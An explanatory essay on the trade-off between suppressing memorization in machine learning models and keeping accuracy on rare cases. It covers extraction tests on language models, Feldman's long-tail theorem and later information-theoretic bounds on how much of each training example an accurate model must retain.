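# Is suppressing memorization compatible with capability on rare cases?

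## What memorization is, and what developers try to suppress

A machine learning model memorizes when it retains information about particular training examples beyond the general patterns in the data as a whole. This can produce very different behaviors. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) shows that Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B continues *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* word for word when given the opening only as far as "Mr. and Mrs. Durs". Suppose instead that a doctor asks a model whether two rarely prescribed drugs interact, and the model answers correctly although only two papers in its training data mention the interaction. That model has also retained specific information that it could not have worked out from the rest of its data, but it has not copied anyone's sentences.

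Developers want to stop a model from reciting its training text but keep its knowledge of rare facts, such as a drug interaction described in only two papers. It is uncertain whether they can do both, because some theory holds that a model must memorize examples it has seen only once to do well on rare cases. A rare case is an input of a kind that appears only a few times in the training data, or one that depends on a fact that appears only a few times. If methods that suppress copying also remove what the model learned from those two papers, it will do worse on rare cases, and average scores will hardly show the loss.

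### How text gets into a model and out again

Developers build a language model by adjusting a large collection of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the token that actually follows more probable. After enough training, a model given "The dog barked at the" will assign a higher probability to "cat" than to "moon". To generate text, software picks a token using the model's probabilities, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again on the longer text. It usually picks at random, in proportion to the probabilities, so one prompt can lead to many different outputs. Under greedy decoding, it always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt always produces the same output.

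Memorized text shows up in a model as a lopsided probability distribution, not as a separate file for each training text. At each step one continuation dominates, much as a loaded die might land on three 95 percent of the time (Lemley and Cooper's comparison). Researchers can seldom identify the weights that hold a given passage, so they study memorization through extraction, which means prompting a model so that it outputs text it has memorized. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) distinguishes memorization, a property of the model that arises in training, from extraction, which happens later and depends on the prompt and the software around the model. A chatbot may therefore never output a passage that its weights still hold.

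### Labels, passages, facts and patterns

Some of the theory concerns label memorization in classifiers, which are models that assign a label to an input. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) counts a training example's label as memorized if the model gets that example right, but a model trained on the same data without it would probably get it wrong. For example, a data set might contain a single photograph of a certain bird species in flight, with the bird visible only as a dark smudge against the sky. If nothing else in the data indicates that such a smudge is a bird, a classifier that labels the photograph correctly has memorized the label, even if it cannot reproduce the photograph. The association may also help with the next photograph of that species in flight, which is why Feldman could prove that accurate learners need such associations when many kinds of example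 are rare.

Verbatim memorization is the ability to reproduce a long passage of training text word for word, as in the Harry Potter case. Whether anyone objects depends partly on the passage's length. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) places stock phrases such as "the cat's out of the bag" at one end of the range and excerpts of several paragraphs from books or articles at the other.

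The drug interaction is an example of factual recall, which means answering from facts stored in the weights, in any wording. A model can correctly answer why cats see well in the dark (their eyes have more rods than ours), even if the fact appeared in its training data only in an encyclopedia article and never as a question. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, reports a comparison of tasks in which factual question answering showed the strongest memorization effect, and the effect grew with model size. Translation and reasoning tended to produce more novel output.

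Generalization is getting an input right by using patterns that hold beyond the training examples, as when a model adds two numbers whose sum it never saw. It is hard to distinguish from memorization by outputs alone. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) give the example of a training text that contains 2 to the power of 100 together with its 31-digit value. A model that later prints the number may have stored it or calculated it. They therefore separate the information a model holds about its particular data set from the information it holds about the process that generates such data. In their experiments, GPT-style models could store about 3.6 bits per parameter, or weight. On real text, the models retained details specific to their training data until that capacity was full, and then general patterns began to displace those details. Because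 storage is finite, a model that uses less of it for software licenses might have more left for other things. The experiments did not test whether the freed space would go to rare facts.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues used invented events to test how far verbatim memorization can be separated from factual recall. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write documents about made-up people and places in five styles, from news articles to blog posts. They then trained several existing Llama and Gemma models further on a mix of 5 percent invented documents and 95 percent ordinary web text, and tested them on questions that only the invented documents could answer. Accuracy rose least after training on structured lists of the bare facts and more after training on varied documents. When the share of fiction was 50 or 100 percent, the models appeared to go straight to verbatim memorization, with no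 visible period of generalization. Training on varied phrasings of a fact seems to help a model use it, whereas repeating the same sentences seems to favor recitation. The researchers caution that some of the gain may come from familiarity with the invented material in general and not from the individual facts.

*Guess or Recall?* (2025), however, reviews earlier work which found that verbatim memorization is entangled with general language ability. A memorized paragraph isn't stored in one place in the model. Many tokens in its opening trigger parts of what follows, and the model's general language ability fills in the rest. These findings are compatible with the fictional-events experiment. A model can learn a fact without learning to recite its source, but a developer who tries to remove a recitation may also damage the abilities it depends on.

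### How researchers test for copying

*How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim cases?* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual test for verbatim memorization. The tester splits a passage from the training data into a prefix and a suffix, usually of 50 tokens each, then prompts the model with the prefix and generates a continuation by greedy decoding. The passage counts as extracted if the continuation matches the suffix exactly. Fifty tokens is about the shortest match that researchers accept as evidence of memorization. It comes to roughly 25 words, longer than a typical English sentence, so a match by luck is unlikely unless the text is very predictable.

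The best-known early measurements come from Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They worked with GPT-Neo, a family of open models with between 125 million and 6 billion parameters, because its training set, an 825-gigabyte collection called the Pile, was public. From it they drew about 500,000 passages, deliberately including many that the Pile contains more than once. Three regularities emerged:

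- Larger models memorized more. A tenfold increase in parameters raised the share of extractable passages by 19 percentage points.
- Repetition made a passage easier to extract, with the share rising roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of copies.
- Longer prompts brought out more. From the largest model the team could extract 33 percent of passages with 50 tokens of context and 65 percent with 450.

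A control experiment supports the view that this is memory rather than skillful guessing. GPT-2, an OpenAI model family trained on different web text, correctly completed about 6 percent of the passages, mostly number sequences and common phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40 percent. These figures are high because the sample was full of repeated text. For the Pile as a whole, the team estimated that at least 1 percent was extractable. The models rarely memorized text that appeared only once in the training data. According to the theory of label memorization, memory is most necessary for such examples, so a low score on the prefix test cannot show that a model has learned nothing from them.

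Later work also finds that larger models memorize more. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) reports less verbatim memorization in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model than in a 3-billion-parameter one trained under the same conditions. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) finds that capacity depends mainly on parameter count and that larger models also memorize faster. Size is not the only factor, though. Carlini and colleagues also tested OPT, a family of models whose developers had removed duplicates from a training set that only partly overlapped with the Pile. A 66-billion-parameter OPT model memorized a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo did, but the team could not tell whether this was due to the deduplication or the different training data.

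The prefix test can both undercount and overcount copying. It undercounts when it misses near-copies. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, an early Llama model's greedy continuation ended in an ellipsis where the book has a period, so the test scored the passage as not extracted. Yet Cooper and colleagues calculated that the same model, under a common method of random sampling, would produce the exact wording about once in seven tries. Newer tests compute such probabilities or accept continuations that differ slightly from the original.

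The test also counts text that a model can hardly be said to remember, such as predictable sequences. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) used a 32-token version of the test to sort the passages that the Pythia family of open models could complete exactly. It separated recitation of text with at least six copies in the training data, reconstruction of predictable sequences such as counting, and recollection, which covered everything else. Recollection made up 4.49 percent of the memorized passages in a model with 70 million parameters and 11.34 percent in one with 12 billion, and it grew faster than any other category. Larger models therefore memorize more text that appears rarely in their training data. This text is not necessarily rare knowledge, since much of the recollected prose was legal or liturgical text in slightly varying versions.

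### Why developers intervene, and where

Developers suppress memorization mainly because of copyright and privacy, which call for suppressing different things. Copyright protects expression, so the legal risk lies chiefly in exact or nearly exact reproduction, the issue in a growing number of lawsuits. A model that states the same facts in new words is much less of a problem. Privacy law and ordinary decency require more, because a model that paraphrases a medical record can still reveal the patient's diagnosis. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, mention health care and customer service as fields where people expect confidentiality and where a leak could put a company in conflict with regulators. A developer who takes privacy seriously therefore has a reason to suppress some factual recall as well, and facts about private individuals are nearly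 always rare.

Developers can act at four points between the raw text and the user:

- In the data, they can delete duplicates and strip out personal details. *Hubble* (2025), a suite of open models for studying memorization, adds two practices: dilution, which surrounds sensitive text with more of other text, and ordering, which places it early in training, where later updates can overwrite it.
- In the training objective or procedure, they can exclude some tokens from what the model learns to predict, or train under differential privacy. This is a guarantee that adding or removing one training record changes the probability of any outcome of training by at most a fixed factor. The usual method limits the influence of each example on the weights and adds random noise.
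- In the weights of a finished model, they can attempt unlearning, which means changing the model so that it behaves as if it had not seen certain data. Further training can also discourage recitation. One such method, ParaPO, trains a model to prefer a summary of a memorized passage to the passage itself. According to Xiong and colleagues, it lowers scores slightly on tests of mathematics, knowledge and reasoning.
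- At the output, they can install a filter that blocks or changes text matching a protected source. The weights stay as they were, and text with small alterations may slip through.

Where developers intervene affects what a model can lose. An output filter leaves both the novel and the drug interaction in the weights, whereas a fact deleted from the training data is gone unless the model can infer it or look it up. The rare knowledge at risk also varies. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) includes little-written languages and dialects, the customs of regions with a small presence on the web, rare diseases, local statutes, and poorly digitized history. Some of this may need only a single stored association, as with the lone bird photograph, while some, such as the text of a statute, may need the exact words. Whether suppression is compatible with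 capability on rare cases therefore depends on which kind of memorization those cases need and which kind each method removes.

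## A theorem about examples seen only once

Feldman proved that classifiers must memorize labels to be accurate when the data has a long tail, meaning that many rare kinds of example together make up a sizeable share of the data. The proof also quantifies how much accuracy a classifier loses on new inputs if it does not memorize the labels of examples it has seen only once.

Feldman wanted to explain why the best classifiers fit their training data so closely. Modern image and text classifiers often get 95 to 100 percent of their training examples right, even when they get only 50 to 80 percent of new ones right. This requires fitting outliers and mislabeled examples too, which seems pointless. Textbooks advised using regularization to keep a model from doing this, yet the best classifiers did it anyway.

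### Subpopulations and the memorization score

Feldman treats the data as a mixture of subpopulations, which are groups of similar examples that share a label, such as photographs of one bird species in flight. A subpopulation's frequency is the probability that a randomly chosen example belongs to it. A learning algorithm receives n labeled examples and must then label new ones from the same mixture. It may have rough information about which frequencies occur, for instance that a few subpopulations are large and thousands are tiny, but not about which subpopulation has which frequency. In the simplest version of the model, all members of a subpopulation are identical, and the labels carry no information about the frequencies.

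In a data set of this kind, some subpopulations appear many times, some never appear, and some appear exactly once. A training example that is the only one from its subpopulation is a singleton. To measure how far a classifier depends on such an example, Feldman turns the definition of label memorization into a score:

mem(A, S, i) = P[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ when A trains on S] − P[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ when A trains on S without example i]

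A is the training algorithm, S is the data set, xᵢ is the i-th example, yᵢ is its label, and h is the trained classifier. The formula uses probabilities because training involves random choices. Suppose that classifiers label the lone photograph of a flying bird correctly 98 percent of the time when trained with it and 10 percent of the time when trained without it. The score is then 0.88, which is above a threshold such as 0.5, so Feldman would call the label memorized. A photograph of a common kind scores close to zero, because the classifier would have learned the same thing from hundreds of similar photographs.

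The average score over a data set equals the expected gap between accuracy on training data and accuracy on new data (strictly, the accuracy on new data of a model trained on one fewer example). A classifier that is 98 percent accurate on its training images and 70 percent accurate on new ones therefore has an average score of about 0.28. Models commonly memorized this much before anyone had shown that it was useful.

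### The price of a missed singleton

The main result is an inequality:

err(A) ≥ opt + τ₁ × E[number of singletons that A's classifier gets wrong]

On the left is the algorithm's expected error on new inputs. The term opt is the lowest error that any algorithm could achieve, which may still be high, since nobody can know the labels of subpopulations that never turned up. The quantity τ₁ (tau-one) is the price of each singleton that the classifier fails to fit. It is the frequency we should expect a subpopulation to have, given that it appeared exactly once in n examples:

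τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

In this formula α is a subpopulation's frequency, and E averages over the frequencies that subpopulations can have. A subpopulation with frequency α appears exactly once with probability nα(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹. The formula applies Bayes' rule by weighting each possible frequency by that probability (the n cancels) and taking the mean.

The proof starts from a classifier's error, which is the sum, over all subpopulations, of each one's frequency multiplied by the chance that the classifier mislabels it. Labels carry no information about frequencies, so the only evidence of a subpopulation's frequency is how often it appeared in the data. Each subpopulation that appeared once has expected frequency τ₁, so getting its label wrong adds τ₁ to the expected error. The algorithm can't make up for this elsewhere, because the best algorithm already does as well as possible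 on every other subpopulation. The full theorem has similar terms for subpopulations that appeared twice, three times and so on.

### A small example

Suppose a training set has 1,000 examples. A tenth of the data comes from 100 atypical subpopulations, each with a frequency of 1 in 1,000. Another tenth comes from 10,000 outlier subpopulations, each with a frequency of 1 in 100,000. The rest comes from a few subpopulations so large that they almost never appear just once.

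| | Atypical | Outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Number of subpopulations | 100 | 10,000 |
| Frequency of each | 1/1,000 | 1/100,000 |
| Expected singletons | 37 | 99 |
| Accuracy at stake if the classifier fits none of them | 3.7 points | 0.1 points |

An atypical subpopulation has a 37 percent chance of appearing exactly once, and an outlier has a chance of about 1 percent. The training set will therefore contain about 136 singletons, of which 37 (27 percent) are atypical. This gives a τ₁ of about 0.00028, or 0.28/n. A classifier that doesn't fit any of the singletons loses up to 3.8 points of accuracy, nearly all of it from the atypical ones. The loss may be smaller because a classifier can still predict some labels correctly without memorizing them.

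An algorithm given the frequencies of the subpopulations could ignore the 99 outliers and lose only a tenth of a point. But an algorithm that has seen only one example of each can't tell which are outliers, so to be sure of the 37 labels that will be useful, it has to memorize all 136. Feldman's central argument is that memorizing outliers is useless in itself, but an algorithm can't avoid it without giving up the atypical examples as well.

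Subpopulations seen twice differ considerably from those seen once. About 97 percent of the subpopulations that appear exactly twice in this data set are atypical. Fitting them also takes little label memorization in Feldman's sense, because if one example is removed, the other still supplies the label.

The best algorithm in this example is not especially accurate either, because about 14 percent of new inputs come from atypical or outlier subpopulations that the training set missed, and even a perfect memorizer can only guess on those. The example also shows why older theory led to the opposite conclusion about memorization. A guarantee that has to hold for any frequencies must cover the case in which every singleton is an outlier, and in that case fitting singletons does not improve accuracy. Anyone who used such a guarantee to decide how much to memorize would therefore fit no singletons.

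### The Zipf example

Feldman's numerical example uses a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common item is half as frequent as the most common, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, τ₁ is about 0.47/n, roughly five times the frequency of the rarest subpopulation. A singleton therefore matters much more on average than it would if it came from the rarest subpopulation. About 17 percent of the training examples are singletons.

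If a classifier got all of these wrong, it would lose 0.17 × 0.47, or about 8 points of accuracy. Feldman's figure is 7 because the example assumes ten equally common classes, so a classifier that has memorized nothing about a singleton still guesses its class correctly a tenth of the time. With two classes, it guesses correctly half the time, and the loss falls to 4 points. These losses are in addition to an error that no algorithm can avoid, about 15 percent with ten classes and 8.5 percent with two.

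### Wrong labels

The same reasoning covers some mislabeled examples. Suppose an annotator labeled a photograph of a flying bird "airplane". If the data set has 200 other photographs of that species in flight, all labeled "bird", a good algorithm should ignore the mistake, and fitting it could do harm. But if this is the only such photograph, the algorithm has no better evidence than the annotator's label. As long as most labels are right, its best policy is to fit such labels, even though that means memorizing this wrong one.

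Feldman makes this exact by multiplying the loss from each missed singleton by a confidence margin. The margin is the probability that the observed label is correct minus the probability of the most likely alternative. If annotators replaced a fifth of all labels with random ones, the margin would be 0.8 where nothing else indicates the label, and the maximum loss in the small example would fall from 3.8 points to about 3. The loss disappears only when the noise is so heavy that the observed label is no longer the best guess.

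In their survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) object that current theory groups atypical examples together with noise. They want models to memorize atypical examples for fairness and to forget noise for privacy and robustness. Feldman's model rules out this separation by assumption, because nothing about a singleton shows where it came from. Real examples often do contain such evidence. A corrupted image file doesn't look like an unusual bird, and a developer can have someone check a doubtful label. Li and colleagues also describe an earlier test based on the tendency of separately trained models to agree on valid rare examples and disagree on outliers.

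So the theorem's loss is partly due to ignorance, and better information about singletons would lower it. Removing errors helps only partly, because a correctly labeled photograph may still come from a subpopulation that will never appear again, and the photograph may give no sign of this.

### From identical points to photographs

Photographs rarely repeat exactly, so classifying one training photograph correctly is of no direct use. Without a further assumption, the theorem would establish nothing about such data, because one could alter a good classifier to give wrong answers on exactly its training images without changing its accuracy on new images.

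Feldman calls the further assumption coupling. An algorithm is coupled if its prediction on a training example tends to agree with its predictions on other members of the same subpopulation. A number λ₁ between 0 and 1 measures the strength of this tendency for singletons. The guaranteed loss from missing a singleton becomes λ₁ × τ₁, so with a coupling of 0.5 it is half as large as with a coupling of 1.

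Coupling depends on both the algorithm and the data. A nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives each new input the label of the most similar training example, is perfectly coupled if the members of each subpopulation are closer to one another than to anything else. Feldman also proved strong coupling for linear classifiers that keep a wide margin between classes, when the data have very many dimensions and different subpopulations have little in common. Deep neural networks are likely to show coupling too, because their last layers behave somewhat like nearest-neighbor rules and somewhat like linear classifiers, but this argument rests only on resemblance. The lack of a proof is a gap in the theory, since neural networks are the models that developers want to stop from memorizing.

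The theorem gives a lower bound on the error of an algorithm that does not fit its singletons, but it does not guarantee that an algorithm that fits them will succeed. *Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures* (Bolatov, Tezekbayev and colleagues, 2023) points this out and works through a continuous case where the errors of both kinds of algorithm can be calculated. Its motivating example is film reviews. Most negative reviews are full of negative phrases, but a few praise the film's promise at length before condemning it. In the mathematical version, positive reviews form one cluster, most negative reviews lie on one side of it, and the rare kind lies on the other. A linear classifier, which can draw only one straight boundary, gets the rare kind wrong however far apart the clusters are. If a tenth of negative reviews are of the rare kind, its error can't fall much below 5 percent. A classifier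 that can represent the rare kind as a separate third cluster can bring its error close to zero.

This supports the general idea but is weaker evidence about singletons. In the simulations of Bolatov and colleagues, a typical training set had 7,000 examples, about 350 of them from the rare cluster. They showed that a model needs spare capacity for rare groups, which is a weaker claim than saying it must memorize single examples.

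### What a limit on memorization costs

Methods that suppress memorization usually limit how much the model can depend on any one example, rather than preventing it from fitting singletons altogether. The theorem covers these methods too. A classifier's error on a singleton equals the error it would have made without training on that example, minus the example's memorization score. With ten classes and nothing else to indicate the label, the error without training on the example is 90 percent. If a method keeps every score at or below 0.5, the classifier must still get at least 40 percent of its singletons wrong. Feldman applies this reasoning to regularization, model compression, and differentially private training.

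The loss depends heavily on how thinly the data cover the subpopulations. Feldman calculated it for ten classes, a Zipf distribution and a limit of 0.5:

| Subpopulations | Training examples | Unavoidable error | Added by the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

Now suppose that one classifier serves two groups of people, each with 5,000 subpopulations of its own, and that the training set has 50,000 examples from one group and 10,000 from the other. The same limit lowers accuracy by 1.5 points for the larger group and 3.5 points for the smaller one. The average loss is about 1.8 points, so a developer who looks only at the average would think the method is nearly harmless. Feldman suggests setting different limits for different groups to balance the losses. But where the limit protects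 privacy, a looser limit for the smaller group would also expose that group's members more.

The theorem concerns labels, so it gives reason to expect a loss on rare cases from any method that weakens the influence of single examples on the model's answers, but not from an output filter, which only prevents recitation and doesn't affect labels. The theorem doesn't settle how much a model must retain besides the label, although *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) suggests that long-tailed data also cause models to retain other details of training examples.

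### Do real data meet the assumptions?

The theorem assumes that labels can't be inferred from the rest of the data. This is plausible for arbitrary facts. For example, nobody can work out a person's birthday from other people's birthdays. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about hallucination in language models. In its analysis, a model that has learned the general rules perfectly must still memorize the facts those rules don't determine, and rules and facts compete for the same limited storage.

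It is less plausible for pictures of birds. A classifier that has seen many other species in flight might well recognize a new smudge as a bird, and so fit the example without memorizing it. Feldman's condition can still hold, because it is enough that the algorithm cannot find the pattern with the computing power it has. A better model may therefore be able to infer a label that a weaker one has to memorize.

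The other main requirement is that a substantial share of the data lies in subpopulations with frequencies near 1/n. Much more frequent subpopulations appear many times, and much rarer ones hardly affect the error. Having many singletons is not enough. If the small example had no atypical subpopulations, it would still have 99 singletons, but ignoring them all would add only a tenth of a point to the error.

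There is good evidence that real data have long tails. Human annotations of SUN, a collection of scene photographs, show a long tail in the number of examples per object class, and another within classes, in the different ways a bus or a person can be partly hidden. It is harder to establish how much of the data belongs to subpopulations with frequency near 1/n, because the subpopulations that matter are those the model distinguishes, and these need not match any human category. Nobody can verify the theory directly, because it starts from an assumed distribution of frequencies. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang acknowledge this in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) and test the theory's predictions on images instead.

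The model may also understate the value of memorization. In it, a memorized singleton helps only with later examples from the same subpopulation. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) proposes that memorization can also help with new combinations of rare features.

### When the loss disappears

Better representations (internal descriptions of the input) reduce the loss in two ways. They make more labels predictable, and they can merge several rare subpopulations into one the model has seen often. For instance, a model that has learned to recognize flight no longer needs a separate example for each species.

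Where memorization remains necessary, better representations also make it interfere less with learning general rules. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, studied data in which a rule determines most labels and the rest are random. A simple linear classifier could not both learn the rule and store the random labels at any strength of regularization, but some larger models could. In experiments based on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the two tasks conflicted much less in deep networks that learned their own representations than in models with fixed representations.

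They still had to store the random labels, because no representation makes an arbitrary fact predictable. Farné and colleagues also found that the regularization strength that works best for applying the rule to new inputs can make a model forget facts. A developer who tunes a model only on common cases could lose rare facts this way while the score goes up.

More data per subpopulation also reduces the added loss. In Feldman's calculations, it fell from 3.5 points to 1.5 when the number of examples for 5,000 subpopulations rose from 10,000 to 50,000. With 500,000 examples, even the rarest subpopulation would appear about 11 times on average, and almost no singletons would remain.

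Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) report experiments that fit this pattern in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*. They gave every training image an extra random label, which a network can predict only by recognizing the individual image, and penalized the network for carrying the information needed to do so. On the full ImageNet, with about 1.3 million photographs, the penalty raised accuracy on new images by 1.5 points, to 68.5 percent. It did not help when they used only small portions of ImageNet, and it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100, a smaller data set. On a version of ImageNet with a long tail, the network could no longer correctly predict the classes with few images.

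The accuracy gain on the full collection is weaker evidence than it seems for the claim that plentiful data make memorization unnecessary. Becker and colleagues saw that gain when they applied the penalty only to the network's last layer, and some of the memorization moved to earlier layers. When they penalized every layer, memorization fell throughout the network and the gain disappeared.

Collecting more data reduces the added loss only if the number of subpopulations doesn't grow along with it. With 25,000 subpopulations instead of 5,000, Feldman's 50,000 examples again left an added loss of about 3 points. In a Zipf distribution, each doubling of rank covers about the same share of the data, so items 1,001 to 2,000 together are about as common as items 10,001 to 20,000. As long as the tail continues, a larger data set includes more examples of subpopulations that had appeared only once,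 but it also includes single examples of rarer ones.

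## How much of an example an accurate model must keep

Feldman's theorem requires a classifier to label the lone bird photograph correctly, but for that it might need to store only a rough outline of the bird and nothing about the clouds. Later theorems show that in some tasks an accurate model must store most of the example, including details irrelevant to the task.

### A task made mostly of noise

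Brown, Bun and colleagues constructed such a task in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (2020), using strings of d zeros and ones. Every string belongs to a cluster, their version of a subpopulation. Each cluster has a small, randomly chosen set of positions where all its strings have the same values. The values at all other positions are random, with 0 and 1 equally likely. The model trains on labeled strings and must then name the cluster of a new one.

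Suppose the strings have 10,000 positions, about 500 of them fixed in each cluster, and the training set contains one example from each of 1,000 clusters. Two members of a cluster agree at the 500 fixed positions and, by chance, at half of the other 9,500, or about 5,250 positions in all. Two unrelated strings agree at about 5,000, give or take 50. The best policy is to choose the cluster whose training example agrees most with the new string, and this is right about 95 percent of the time.

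This policy uses all 10,000 positions of every stored example, although 9,500 of them are noise. Nothing in a single example distinguishes the fixed positions from the rest. The evidence for the right cluster is a slight excess of agreements across the whole string, so discarding positions weakens it. If the model kept only 1,000 positions per example, a new string would agree with the right example at about 525 of them and with a wrong one at about 500, give or take 16. Dozens of the 999 wrong clusters would then match better than the right one by chance.

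Brown and colleagues proved that any algorithm with nearly the best possible accuracy must keep on the order of d bits about most of its singletons, whether it saves space by keeping fewer positions or by using another encoding. Their proof method can guarantee at most about 72 percent of the bits, though they conjecture that the true figure is close to 100 percent. Checking a new string against one particular cluster would take far fewer bits, but a model that chooses among 1,000 clusters must be reliable enough to avoid 999 possible false matches.

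If the fixed positions were known, the model would need to store only about 300 bits instead of 10,000, enough to record twenty of those positions and their values. Twenty are enough to identify a cluster, since a string from another cluster matches all of them only about once in a million times. The fixed positions can be found from 20 examples of a cluster, because a position that is not fixed has the same value in all 20 only about once in 500,000 times. Without enough examples, the learner must store useless details because it can't distinguish them from useful ones, just as Feldman's learner had to fit useless outliers because it couldn't distinguish them from useful examples.

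Another of their tasks is closer to text prediction. Each cluster has a reference string, and a training example is the opening of that string, cut off at a random point, with some bits flipped. Given a new opening, the model must predict the next bit. That bit can be at any position, so a model that has seen only one example from a cluster needs nearly all of it. It must keep the flipped bits too, because it can't tell from one example which bits are wrong. For this task, the proof shows that a nearly optimal model holds almost all the information in its singletons.

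### Separating the excess from useful knowledge

These results have two limitations: they cover artificial binary data, and they depend on clusters that appear exactly once. Feldman, Guy Kornowski and Xin Lyu address both in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*. They measure excess memorization, which is the information a model holds about its particular training examples beyond what it holds about the distribution they came from:

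mem = I(M; X₁…Xₙ | θ) = I(M; X₁…Xₙ) − I(M; θ)

M is the trained model, X₁…Xₙ are the training examples, and θ describes the true distribution. I stands for mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The "| θ" means we measure this for an observer who already knows the true distribution. In the task with fixed positions, that observer knows those positions and their values, so only information about the coin flips counts as excess.

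This definition, applied loosely to the drug interaction described at the start, would count the interaction itself as knowledge of the distribution and the exact wording of the two papers as excess, which a developer would be glad to lose. The bounds matter for suppression because a model with few examples may be unable to discard the excess without also losing the useful knowledge.

### From accuracy to memory

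The argument concerns a simple problem. A model trains on n examples from one cluster and must then distinguish new members of the cluster from background data. The proof has four steps:

1. To classify new members well, the model must hold some information about them. If its error rate is at most one third, it needs at least a third of a bit.
2. The model has never seen the new member, so all its information about it came through the training examples. The data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, implies that the model can't hold more information about the new member than about those examples.
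3. If the new member is only weakly related to the training examples, a stronger version of the inequality applies. The model's information about the new member is at most ρ times its information about the training examples, where ρ is less than 1. It must therefore hold at least 1/(3ρ) bits about the training examples.
4. Some of this may be useful knowledge of θ. A second inequality of the same kind limits that share to a fraction τ, so the excess is at least (1 − τ)/(3ρ) bits.

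The weaker the relation between old and new examples, the more the model must remember. If every 10,000 bits it keeps about the training data give at most one bit about a new case, it must keep thousands of bits to get even a third of a bit about that case.

The main application is to Gaussian clusters, in which each example is a list of d numbers scattered around an unknown center. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu made each number weakly correlated with the center, but strongly enough that one example allows accurate classification. Ignoring a constant factor, this correlation is 0.1 when d is 10,000. Two members of the cluster then have a correlation of 0.01 in each number. With one training example, ρ is the square of that, or 1/10,000. With n examples, (1 − τ)/ρ is about d/n.

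### One, ten and a hundred examples

For the task with fixed positions, now in its two-way form, they found a much faster decline, to about d/2^(2n) bits. With d = 10,000, the two formulas give these amounts of excess memorization, in bits for all n examples together:

| Examples from the cluster | Gaussian cluster, d/n | Fixed positions, d/2^(2n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 |
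| 100 | 100 | effectively 0 |

The table leaves out constants and logarithms, so it shows how fast the requirement falls rather than how many bits a real model would hold. The constants can matter. If the correlation in the Gaussian case is just strong enough for a 1 percent error rate after one example, the full formula guarantees about 3,000 bits rather than 10,000.

In the Gaussian case, averaging more examples reduces the noise, so each averaged number is a clearer signal and the model needs fewer of them. An algorithm that averages the examples and keeps only about d/n of the numbers comes close to the lower bound, as long as n is below a small multiple of the square root of d. That square root is 100 here, so the last row is at or beyond the edge of the range where a matching algorithm is known. The total is also spread over more examples as n grows, so it comes to 10,000 bits per example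 in the first row, 100 in the second and 1 in the third.

With fixed positions, a second example lets the model discard every position where the two differ, which removes half the noise and nearly doubles the share of useful positions, from 5 percent to almost 10. Doubling that share cuts the number of positions the model needs to about a quarter, because useful agreements grow in proportion to the number of positions, while the effect of chance grows only with its square root. After ten examples, about 19 accidental matches remain beside the 500 fixed positions. The proof covers n only up to a small multiple of log d, which is about 9 here, so the entries for 10 and 100 examples extend the formula beyond its proven range.

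How much of a rare example an accurate model must keep depends on what makes that kind of example recognizable. If a few exact features identify it, the model needs to keep little of each example after seeing several, but if it differs from the background in thousands of slight tendencies, the model must keep much more of each one until it has seen many more.

This also separates excess memorization from label memorization. A second example from a subpopulation is enough to make Feldman's label memorization score low for both examples, but in the Gaussian case it only halves the excess memorization the model must hold.

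For data with many clusters, Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu showed that the memory requirements of the clusters add up. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common clusters and 7,000 training examples. Only about six clusters would appear exactly once, so a bound based on singletons would require very little memory. But a typical cluster would have about seven examples, and in the Gaussian case the total requirement would still be on the order of 1,000 × 10,000/7, or 1.4 million bits. Excess memorization is therefore still necessary even with enough data to nearly eliminate singletons and the loss in Feldman's theorem.

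### Can a model avoid revealing its training set?

Other work defines memorization by tracing, which means using a model to determine which examples were in its training set. In 2024, Attias and colleagues studied problems in which an algorithm chooses parameters to minimize an average loss. They proved that in some of these problems, for every accurate algorithm there is a data distribution on which an adversary can use the algorithm's output to identify a large share of the training examples, with few false alarms.

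Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025), in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, found a way to avoid this. They take the output of any algorithm for such a problem, compress it at random into far fewer dimensions, add noise and expand it again. The gap between the loss on training data and the loss on new data hardly changes, but an adversary who flags a fixed share of the training examples must now also flag many examples that were not used in training. This does not contradict the earlier theorem, because the theorem requires the algorithm's output to stay within a fixed size and the expanded outputs can become extremely large.

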